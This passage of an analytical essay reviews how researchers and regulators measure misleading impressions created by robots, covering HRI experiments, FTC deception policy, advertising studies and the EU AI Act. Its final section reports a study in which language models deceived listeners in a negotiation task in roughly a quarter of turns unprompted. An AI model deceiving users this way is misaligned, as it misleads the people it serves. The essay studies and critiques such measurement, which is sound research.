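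The robot could exaggerate, switch, stay ambiguous or go straight to its target. It chose among these strategies at random for half the participants. For the other half, it used a version of a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making a series of choices that each depend on the current state. Whenever the robot used a strategy, the program moved half of that strategy's probability to less-used strategies, which made repetition less likely without creating an obvious pattern.

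Ayub and colleagues scored each round by the average distance between the slider and the true target:

Error = (1/*τ*) ∫ |*T* − *μ*(*t*)| d*t*

*T* is the true target, *μ*(*t*) is the position of the slider at time *t*, and *τ* is the length of the round. The error ranges from 0, if the person pointed to the true target throughout, to 1, if they pointed to the false one throughout. A second score, "confusion", measures how much people moved the slider back and forth, with more weight on late movements.

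After the first four rounds, the adaptive robot produced significantly higher errors than the random one. Ayub and colleagues conclude that the adaptive robot can keep deceiving people over many encounters. But the average error with this robot stayed between 0.47 and 0.57, and in 19 of the 20 rounds it did not differ significantly from 0.5. The slider started in the middle, so a participant who never moved it would have had an error of 0.5.

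Ayub and colleagues count this as deception because they define a person as deceived if she believes in the false target or is uncertain about the true one. Under a definition that requires a misleading impression, uncertainty is not enough. If we read the slider as a probability, people started each round at 0.5 and on average ended as far from the truth as they began. The robot kept them from learning its goal but did not, on average, give them a false idea of it. The average could conceal some rounds in which exaggeration misled people and others in which a straight path informed them. Checking this would require the errors for each strategy, but Ayub and colleagues report them only for each round.

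The distinction between uncertainty and false belief also matters for the guests and the hidden camera. The robot's averted eyes may leave a guest unsure, perhaps rightly, whether anything is recording, or they may convince her that nothing is, which is false. A researcher who averaged the answers of guests who were sure they were being recorded and guests who were sure they were not could wrongly conclude that the guests were uncertain.

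### A false belief that the robot did not cause

In *Can You Handle The Truth?*, Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave people a false belief and had a robot try to correct it. The 98 participants watched an experimenter put a red, a green and a blue ball into three boxes. While each participant filled in a questionnaire outside the room, the experimenter swapped two of the balls. The participant then returned and asked Pepper, a humanoid robot, for the balls in a set order, and Pepper pointed to a box each time.

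Pepper tracked the person's belief with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities covering where the balls were, where the person thought they were, which ball the person had asked for and how the person had responded. Pepper tried to correct the outdated belief with 50 of the participants and went along with the mistaken instructions of the other 48.

Of the 50 people Pepper tried to correct, 42 rejected the correction. Some said they had been "surprised and suspicious", and others trusted the experimenter more than the robot, though the experimenter had moved the balls. People evidently don't always believe a robot, at least when it contradicts what they have seen.

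The truth is as clear here as in Dragan and colleagues' experiments, and a participant who insists on the wrong box shows what she believes. But the false belief came from the experimenter rather than the robot's signals, so on Danaher's first-pass definition the experimenter deceived the participants and the robot did not. The robot that went along with people's instructions is a less clear case, because it had information that could have corrected them and did not use it. It left a false impression in place, but the first-pass definition mentions only creating one.

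In questionnaires, participants rated the robot that told them the truth and the robot that let their mistake stand about equally for trust, warmth and competence. The eight people who accepted the correction rated Pepper as more morally trustworthy than the 42 who rejected it did, but this is weak evidence because the group was so small. Some of the eight said they believed the robot because they generally expect technology to be precise, so their trust may have come before the correction rather than resulted from accepting it.

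### Tricks that people notice

Turkish ice cream sellers tease customers by holding out a cone on a long rod and whisking it away. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm did the same with an imitation cone. It bounced the cone from side to side, twisted it away from the approaching hand, swung it through arcs and waved it out of reach before offering it. Each of the 90 people in the analysis received both this teasing handover and an ordinary one, in random order. The researchers had told them that a robot would hand them something, but had not mentioned any tricks.

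People rated the teasing handover as more deceptive, but also more pleasant, engaging and challenging. They thought the robot was more competent but less reliable, less ethical and less safe. Most of these differences were large. The length of the tricks made no significant difference, and people who got hold of the cone during the tricks felt no safer than those who did not.

A high deceptiveness rating from these people means that they noticed the tricks. After a few failed grabs, nobody can have thought that the robot was just handing over a cone. Any false beliefs were brief and concerned where the cone would be next. Kim and colleagues did not score these beliefs, but they could have tried, because a sensor tracked each person's hand 120 times a second to control the robot's dodges. A hand that closes on empty air where the cone had seemed to be heading is fairly good evidence of a wrong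 expectation, unless the person was too slow.

Trust fell in this experiment even though the tricks were harmless and in plain view. In the experiment with the balls, trust did not differ between the groups, even though one robot had given people a false belief. Lower trust is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a false belief.

### Beliefs about the robot itself

The experiments with targets, balls and cones are about goals and objects, while philosophers worry more about what people think robots are. Ciardo, Bolis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are social robots inherently deceptive?* that deception is hard to define. They propose a working definition in which it arises from a mismatch between ordinary and scientific mental models of a robot, "at a particular level of analysis".

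Suppose someone moves her sofa and says that her robot vacuum cleaner "thinks" the sofa is still by the window. An engineer who describes the robot in terms of stored information might agree, because its map still shows the sofa there. If she meant that the robot has conscious thoughts, he would probably say she was wrong. Whether she is deceived therefore depends on what she meant by "thinks".

This definition specifies what to compare a user's view with, which most effect-based definitions leave vague. But it leaves out the robot's signals, so it covers someone who got a mismatched model of robots from films and has never met one. Taken literally, it counts nearly every mistake about how a robot works as deception, including the owner's misreading of the red battery light. It also does little to settle whether a robot feels anything, because there is no agreed scientific model of feeling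 to compare the owner's view with.

Ciardo and colleagues also ran an exploratory experiment, adapting a standard psychological test to see how people understood the behaviour of a robot that was neither social nor humanoid. The results provisionally support the claim that people readily attribute mental states, such as false beliefs, even to a robot like this, without any misleading story or complicated interaction. If so, removing a robot's face or friendly voice may not stop people from describing it as having a mind.

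In such a test, participants attribute a false belief to the robot, so their answers do not show that they themselves are mistaken about the robot. Datteri, one of the experiment's authors, distinguishes between attributing mental states to a robot and believing that it has them, and that distinction applies here too. Ciardo and colleagues say that their results, like many others in the field, need careful scrutiny, which will require roboticists, psychologists and philosophers to work together.

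### Emotional deception in older adults

van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, tried to find out whether a robot's displays of emotion deceive older people. Fourteen residents of two retirement villages, aged 61 to 90, completed eight short sessions over four weeks in which Pepper taught them about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. Ten of them met an emotive Pepper in four sessions and a neutral one in the other four. The emotive version spoke faster and higher when "happy", for example, and lowered its head when "sad". The remaining four people met only the neutral version.

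Because emotional deception is a subjective response, van Maris and colleagues measured it indirectly. They reasoned that if people saw the emotive robot as more intelligent or more of a social being, its behaviour might have deceived them. The group that met both the emotive and neutral versions of Pepper rated it higher for social presence than the group that met only the neutral version (p = 0.046). The researchers took this as a sign that some deception may have occurred.

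This one difference is weak evidence. The two questionnaires covered 13 qualities, and none of the other 12 differed between the groups in the same analysis. If the 13 tests were independent and the emotions had no effect, there would still be about a 49% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The comparison group also had only four people. When van Maris and colleagues compared the ten people's ratings of the emotive robot with the same people's ratings of the neutral one, they found no significant differences.

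A bigger sample would not solve the other problem, which is the wording of the questions. The items for social presence include "Sometimes the robot seems to have real feelings" and "I can imagine the robot to be a living creature". A person could sincerely agree with both while being certain that Pepper feels nothing, much as a theatregoer could with a puppet, because the items are about how the robot seems and what she can imagine.

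After the sessions, the researchers explained emotional deception to the participants and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three of the 14 said that it had, and all three found this acceptable. But they had been told that a robot deceives its user when it displays emotions, which may give the user a wrong idea of its abilities. One participant replied, "I guess it was deceptive, as it showed some form of emotions." This participant applied the definition correctly, but the reply doesn't show whether they ever thought the emotions were real. Another participant said that Pepper was a machine and therefore not deceptive, which is better evidence of what that person believed.

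The researchers also recorded people's faces, voices, heart rates and skin responses. Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2021) explain in *A New Perspective on Robot Ethics* that they could not use the video to study the effect of the robot's emotions, because people reacted to the lesson instead, for instance by laughing when their guess at the length of the Great Wall of China was far off. Better recordings of arousal would not have shown what people believed either, since a sad story can quicken the pulse of someone who knows it is fiction.

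The 2021 paper concludes that there seem to be no adequate tools for determining the ethical impact of long-term contact between social robots and older people. It also questions whether developers should keep building such robots while nobody can measure the harm. The question is fair for emotional deception, but the experiments on motion show that researchers can measure some misleading impressions quite well.

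### Why some beliefs are easier to score

How people act on their beliefs about goals and objects depends on exactly what they believe. A player who wants to grab the bottle first will reach for the one she thinks the robot is going for. Someone who wants the green ball will insist on the box she thinks it is in. The researcher has given both of them a reason to get the answer right, so pretending to believe something else would hurt their chances.

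No action is tied so closely to the belief that Pepper is sad. A resident might pat its arm because she thinks it is suffering, because she is playing along, or out of habit when she sees a drooping head. She loses nothing if she is wrong, and no later event will show her or anyone else whether Pepper was sad. In contrast, Dragan and colleagues' participants saw which target the robot reached.

Researchers also agree on the right answer about the bottle and the ball, but not about feelings, on which ethical behaviourism and Turkle's standard differ. Even a perfect record of what the 14 residents believed about Pepper's emotions would therefore not settle whether they were mistaken.

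Some beliefs about robots are easy to score, as beliefs about the world often are. In one of the studies that Esposito and colleagues reviewed, Kazunori Terada and Akira Ito had a robot move slowly and then suddenly much faster than people expected. This misled people about how fast the robot could move, which anyone can measure. Terada and Ito asked whether people felt that the robot had outwitted them, but they could as easily have asked people beforehand how fast it could go and compared the answers with its actual top speed.

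The same kind of test could show what people believe a robot can see, record or understand. A researcher could ask guests to put a confidential letter where the robot could not film it, and count how many left it in view of the robot's hidden camera when its eyes pointed elsewhere. This would directly test hidden state deception. Esposito and colleagues found that researchers have mostly studied lies and misleading cues, and seldom robots that conceal something.

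## How other fields test for misleading impressions

Consumer-protection agencies have long judged advertisements by the impressions they give people. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can find an advertisement deceptive without proving that the seller meant to deceive, so its approach resembles effect-based definitions of robotic deception.

### The reasonable consumer

The US Federal Trade Commission (1983), or FTC, explained its approach in a letter to Congress known as the *FTC Policy Statement on Deception*. It finds a business practice deceptive when three conditions hold:

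- The practice, which may be a statement, an omission or some other conduct, is likely to mislead consumers.
- Those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The practice is "material", meaning that it is likely to affect people's choice of a product or their conduct towards it.

The FTC doesn't need to find anyone who holds a false belief, because the practice only has to be likely to mislead. It could in principle object to a robot cat before any were used in care homes. The FTC also doesn't have to prove what the seller intended, but evidence of intention helps its case, because it presumes that an interpretation of a claim is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it.

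The second condition separates deception from error, a distinction Danaher tries to draw by requiring an ulterior end. The FTC quotes an earlier ruling that a company may advertise "Danish pastry" even if a few people believe it all comes from Denmark. By the same reasoning, a robot cat with a red battery light isn't deceptive just because one owner thinks it is angry with her. But an interpretation can be reasonable without being the only one, and misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough to meet the condition. If a third of owners thought the cat was angry, its maker could hardly dismiss that as one owner's mistake.

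When a company targets children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC considers the effect on a reasonable member of that group. A company that marketed robot cats for people with dementia could not defend itself by showing that engineering students are not misled by them. However, it is hard to say what a reasonable person with dementia would think, because people with mild and severe dementia may respond to the same cat very differently.

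The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, and accurate small print may not correct a misleading one. Its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* requires any necessary qualification to be prominent and unambiguous enough to overcome the misleading impression. The words "battery operated" on a robot's box would do little to correct the impression of a resident who never sees the box.

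### Applying the policy to robots

In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots*, Hartzog (2015) argues that the FTC should take the lead in protecting people who buy and use robots. Some of the article's examples are ordinary false advertising. Companies speed up promotional videos to make robots look faster, or show features that do not exist yet. One crowdfunding video simulated advanced speech recognition that the advertised home robot did not have. The FTC has objected to similar tricks before, including a Volvo commercial in which a monster truck crushed every car except the Volvo, whose frame had extra reinforcement, and a Campbell's soup advertisement in which marbles at the bottom of the bowl made the vegetables more visible.

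Hartzog thinks robots are especially easy to oversell because people get their ideas of what robots can do from films and books. The article also discusses "Wizard of Oz" setups, in which a hidden person operates a robot that seems to act by itself, as a researcher did with the orange cat Sanne. People may tell such a robot things they would not tell a human, without realizing a human is listening.

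In all these cases, someone can check the facts by timing the robot, testing its speech recognition or finding the operator. Hartzog also quotes researchers who worry that a robot may appear to have an emotional response when it doesn't, but those facts are much harder to establish. He doesn't think all deception by robots is unlawful, since some of it may be no worse than a salesperson's exaggeration.

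The article is a legal argument and does not measure what consumers believe. That may not matter for a faked video, because the FTC can often tell what an advertisement implies by examining it. In other cases, the FTC requires outside evidence that reasonable consumers understand the advertisement the way the agency alleges. It might well need such evidence to show that a robot's drooping head implies sadness.

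### Beliefs that an advertisement creates or exploits

A survey can provide this evidence, but it isn't enough to find that many customers hold a false belief, because they may have held it before they saw the advertisement. Russo, Metcalf and Stephens (1981) added comparison groups to address this problem in *Identifying Misleading Advertising*.

The researchers tested ten magazine advertisements that each made a claim they judged false or misleading. They prepared a corrected version of each advertisement, changing only the misleading part. For example, one advertisement listed a banana at 85 calories when an average banana has 101, so the corrected version listed 101. The analysis covered 82 people from community organizations around Chicago. Each person saw the original version of some advertisements and the corrected version of others, and answered questions about the remaining products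 without seeing an advertisement.

Russo and colleagues counted only false beliefs that would help the seller. Someone who underestimates a banana's calories at 80 may buy more bananas because of the mistake, but the seller would want to correct someone who overestimates them at 150. With robots, mistakes in either direction can be profitable, since a company may gain when people overestimate a robot's affection or underestimate what its cameras record.

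The table gives the share of people with such a false belief for five of the products.

| Product and false belief | Original advertisement | No advertisement | Corrected advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dole bananas: fewer calories than they have | 92% | 44% | 20% |
| Chevrolet Nova: the car in the picture costs less than it does | 65% | 0% | 16% |
| Carlton cigarettes: every rival brand has much more tar | 92% | 94% | 40% |
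| Granola bars: more nutritious than they are | 82% | 87% | 56% |
| Cheerios: more nutritious than they are | 68% | 60% | 69% |

Significantly more people were mistaken after seeing the banana and car advertisements than without seeing them, so these advertisements created false beliefs. Russo and colleagues call this incremental misleadingness. The cigarette advertisement did not make more people mistaken, because nearly everyone already was. But far fewer people were mistaken after seeing the corrected version, so Russo and colleagues conclude that the original exploited an existing mistake. They found this exploitive misleadingness in four advertisements besides the banana and car ones.

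When a corrected advertisement makes no difference, the result is hard to interpret. The Cheerios correction may have failed because people ignored it, or because the original did not exploit anything. The granola result is also doubtful, because the groups had only 17 and 16 people and a standard two-sided test on the published proportions gives a p-value of about 0.10.

Even a clear difference can have another explanation. The corrected cigarette advertisement listed low-tar rival brands, so it taught people something new. The original failed to teach them this, but that may not be the same as exploiting their ignorance. Russo and colleagues reply that regulators are often justified in requiring advertisers to provide information, as with drug warnings, but whether to do so depends on how much harm the mistake does.

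The distinction between creating a belief and exploiting one matters for robots because many people form ideas about robots before meeting one. Danaher's first-pass definition doesn't clearly cover a robot that merely benefits from an impression people got from a film, although the company selling the robot may profit just as much as if the robot had created that impression.

Russo and colleagues also checked whether the corrections had weakened the advertisements' legitimate claims. On average, 73% of people answered correctly about these claims after seeing either version, compared with 44% of those who saw neither. Someone studying robot pets could similarly measure comfort as well as belief. If a cat without its purr comforted people equally well, the maker could remove the purr with little loss. If the comfort depended on the false belief, the solution would not be so easy. Russo and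 colleagues do not apply their corrected-advertisement test when a true and a false belief are linked in this way, because a regulator then has to weigh the benefit of the true belief against the harm of the false one.

### A worked example with a whimpering robot

In this invented example, researchers randomly assign 200 people to spend an hour with one of two robots, identical except that one whimpers when it falls over and the other is silent. Afterwards, they ask everyone whether the robot feels pain. Of the 100 people who met the whimpering robot, 40 say yes, compared with 15 of the 100 who met the silent one.

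The difference is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance between repeated experiments of this size, is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 100) ≈ 0.061

The 95% confidence interval is 0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.061, or roughly 13 to 37 percentage points. The whimper very probably makes more people say that the robot feels pain, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Without the second group, a researcher might have attributed all 40 yes answers to the whimper. The 15 people who said yes about the silent robot may have been responding to its face, or may have already believed that robots feel pain.

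A third group who never met either robot could help distinguish these explanations. If 12 out of 100 people who read a neutral description of the robot say it feels pain, the whimpering robot has created most of the belief. If 38 say so, the whimpering robot has hardly changed what people think, and in Russo and colleagues' terms it may be exploiting an existing belief. But the silent robot would then have lowered the figure from 38 to 15, perhaps because people who expected it to cry out noticed that it didn't.

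### What the control group leaves open

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't show whether people mean what they say. A whimper gives people something to play along with, so it may increase pretence as well as belief. Suppose the researchers then ask everyone who said yes whether they meant it literally, and 20 of the 40 in the whimper group and 10 of the 15 in the other group say they did. The difference would fall to 10 points, with an interval of roughly 0 to 20, and most of the whimper's apparent effect on belief would have been an effect on how people talk.

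The follow-up could also make the effect look too small, as could any question that makes a belief sound foolish. Russo and colleagues illustrate a related problem with an imaginary lottery advertisement about the joys of spending a million dollars. If researchers ask people about their chances of winning, most will correctly say they are small, but the question has made them think about odds the advertisement encouraged them to ignore. Similarly, someone may comfort a whimpering robot all afternoon and not consider whether it can suffer until a researcher asks.

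Even if all 40 answers were sincere, the experiment would not show that 40 people were wrong, because Turkle and Danaher disagree about what would make a robot's feelings genuine. Russo and colleagues' method requires a verifiable claim. Where a claim is too subjective to verify, they suggest testing a more specific belief that goes with it. The researchers could ask people what makes the robot whimper. If people think it whimpers because something inside it has broken, when a tilt sensor actually triggers a recording, an engineer can show that they are mistaken. This would establish that they have a misleading impression of why the robot whimpers, but not of whether it feels pain.

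A person with severe dementia may be unable to answer any of these questions, and neither her behaviour nor her carers' reports would reliably show what she believes. Under the FTC's policy, an investigator should consider this group's impressions, but the policy includes no method for discovering them. An agency could decide from the robot's design that it is likely to mislead such residents, as the FTC does with many implied claims. That might protect them, but the decision would rest on the agency's judgement rather than a measurement.

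### The duty to disclose in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act avoids the need to measure beliefs by requiring disclosure. Under Article 50, providers must design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots and "robotic companion pets" among the systems covered. However, a pet has to meet the Act's definition of an AI system, so a robot cat that only plays fixed sounds when touched may fall outside the rule.

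Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Dent (2026) reported in *EU announces new rules on AI transparency* that the rules are now enforceable across the EU. However, Fadilpašić (2026) notes in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that penalties for high-risk AI are on hold. The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission (2026) approved their content in July and planned to adopt them formally once all the translations were ready. By 5 November, the Commission's download page had versions in several EU languages.

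According to the guidelines, one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. But periodic reminders are likely to be necessary if the system interacts with vulnerable people, such as the elderly, or if users may become emotionally attached to it. The system must also disclose what it is when someone asks or when the exchange suggests they are confused about it. This duty would have been relevant to Elisabeth, the Swedish resident who asked whether a robot cat was alive, but it falls on the provider, and she asked a care worker. The cat could only purr, so it could not have answered her. Regular reminders might also have the effect that Swedish staff called cruel.

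Providers do not have to give notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, given the context of use, that the interaction is artificial. A talking robot vacuum cleaner might qualify for this exemption. The exemption would be much harder to justify for a furry, purring robot in a dementia ward.

A notice that a robot is artificial addresses only some misleading impressions. It could correct a resident who thinks the cat is a living animal, if she understands and remembers the notice, but not someone who knows the cat is a machine and thinks it is fond of her. Article 50 also requires organizations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it, which covers one capacity that a robot might conceal. It contains no similar duty for a camera that only records.

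Russo and colleagues' design could show whether the notices work. In the invented experiment, another 100 people would meet a whimpering robot that first announces that it is an AI system. If 38 of them still said it felt pain, the notice would have had little effect on that belief, perhaps because they already knew it was a machine.

### Scoring how far a conversation moves someone from the truth

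Researchers who study language models have a measure that covers several beliefs at once. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, call it "belief misalignment". It compares how far a listener's beliefs are from the truth before and after a conversation:

Misalignment = (1/*n*) × (Σ|*φ*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ(after)| − Σ|*φ*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ(before)|)

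Here *φ*ᵢ is 1 if fact *i* is true and 0 if false, *b*ᵢ is the probability the listener gives to it being true, and *n* is the number of things the speaker said. Before rescaling, a positive score means the conversation moved the listener away from the truth.

One of the paper's tasks involves a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house. The house has a garage and a basement, but it is not big, has no backyard and is in a neighbourhood that is not quiet. To use invented numbers, suppose the buyer first assigns a probability of 0.5 to the house having each of five features: a garage, a basement, a large size, a backyard and a quiet neighbourhood. Her total distance from the truth is then 2.5. The seller makes two remarks, that the house is big and that the neighbourhood is quiet, and the buyer raises both probabilities to 0.9. The distance rises to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.3, which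 gives a score of (3.3 − 2.5)/2 = 0.4.

If the seller then truthfully mentions the garage and the basement, and her belief in each also rises to 0.9, the distance falls back to 2.5 and the score is 0. She still has two false beliefs that may bring her to the house. Adding up the facts lets truths cancel out lies, so a researcher who used the measure for robots should report each belief separately. Otherwise, a robot's honest explanation of its battery and motors could offset a false impression about its camera in the score.

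Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate how deceptive 60 dialogues were. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788, higher than any of the four other measures tested. The next best measure, how much the listener's beliefs changed, whether towards the truth or away from it, correlated at 0.738. A count of false statements correlated at 0.609. This somewhat supports judging deception by its effect on the listener. But the raters judged dialogues between other speakers, and the study did not test the raters' own beliefs about the houses or charities.

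The listener was also a language model, and a language model estimated its beliefs, so the method did not measure any person's beliefs. The researchers did not prompt the listener to suspect deception, and in their formal model the listener takes almost every statement as true. A human buyer, however, may not fully trust what a seller says, and a human user may act as if they believe a robot when they do not.

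The paper reports that language models deceived in about 26% of their turns without being told to. This figure seems to be based not on belief misalignment but on a simpler measure, the share of statements that a judging model labelled deceptive, because it matches the average of that measure across the four tasks. The paper also reports an average rate of 43% for models trained with human feedback. The models tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, are now old, so neither figure is a guide to current models.

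Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a small model to keep belief misalignment low in the house task. It scored 0.11 for misalignment, compared with 0.49 for a standard version of the model. It was also less successful at the task, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.53. A company that found the same trade-off in a companion robot would have to make the robot somewhat less appealing to make it less misleading.

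Researchers could use the same before-and-after comparison with people who meet a robot. They could ask guests how likely it is that the robot is recording, that a person is controlling it, and that it will remember them tomorrow, then ask again after an hour. If a resident cannot answer, a language model's estimate of her beliefs from a transcript would be another second-hand report, and nobody could check it against her own account.
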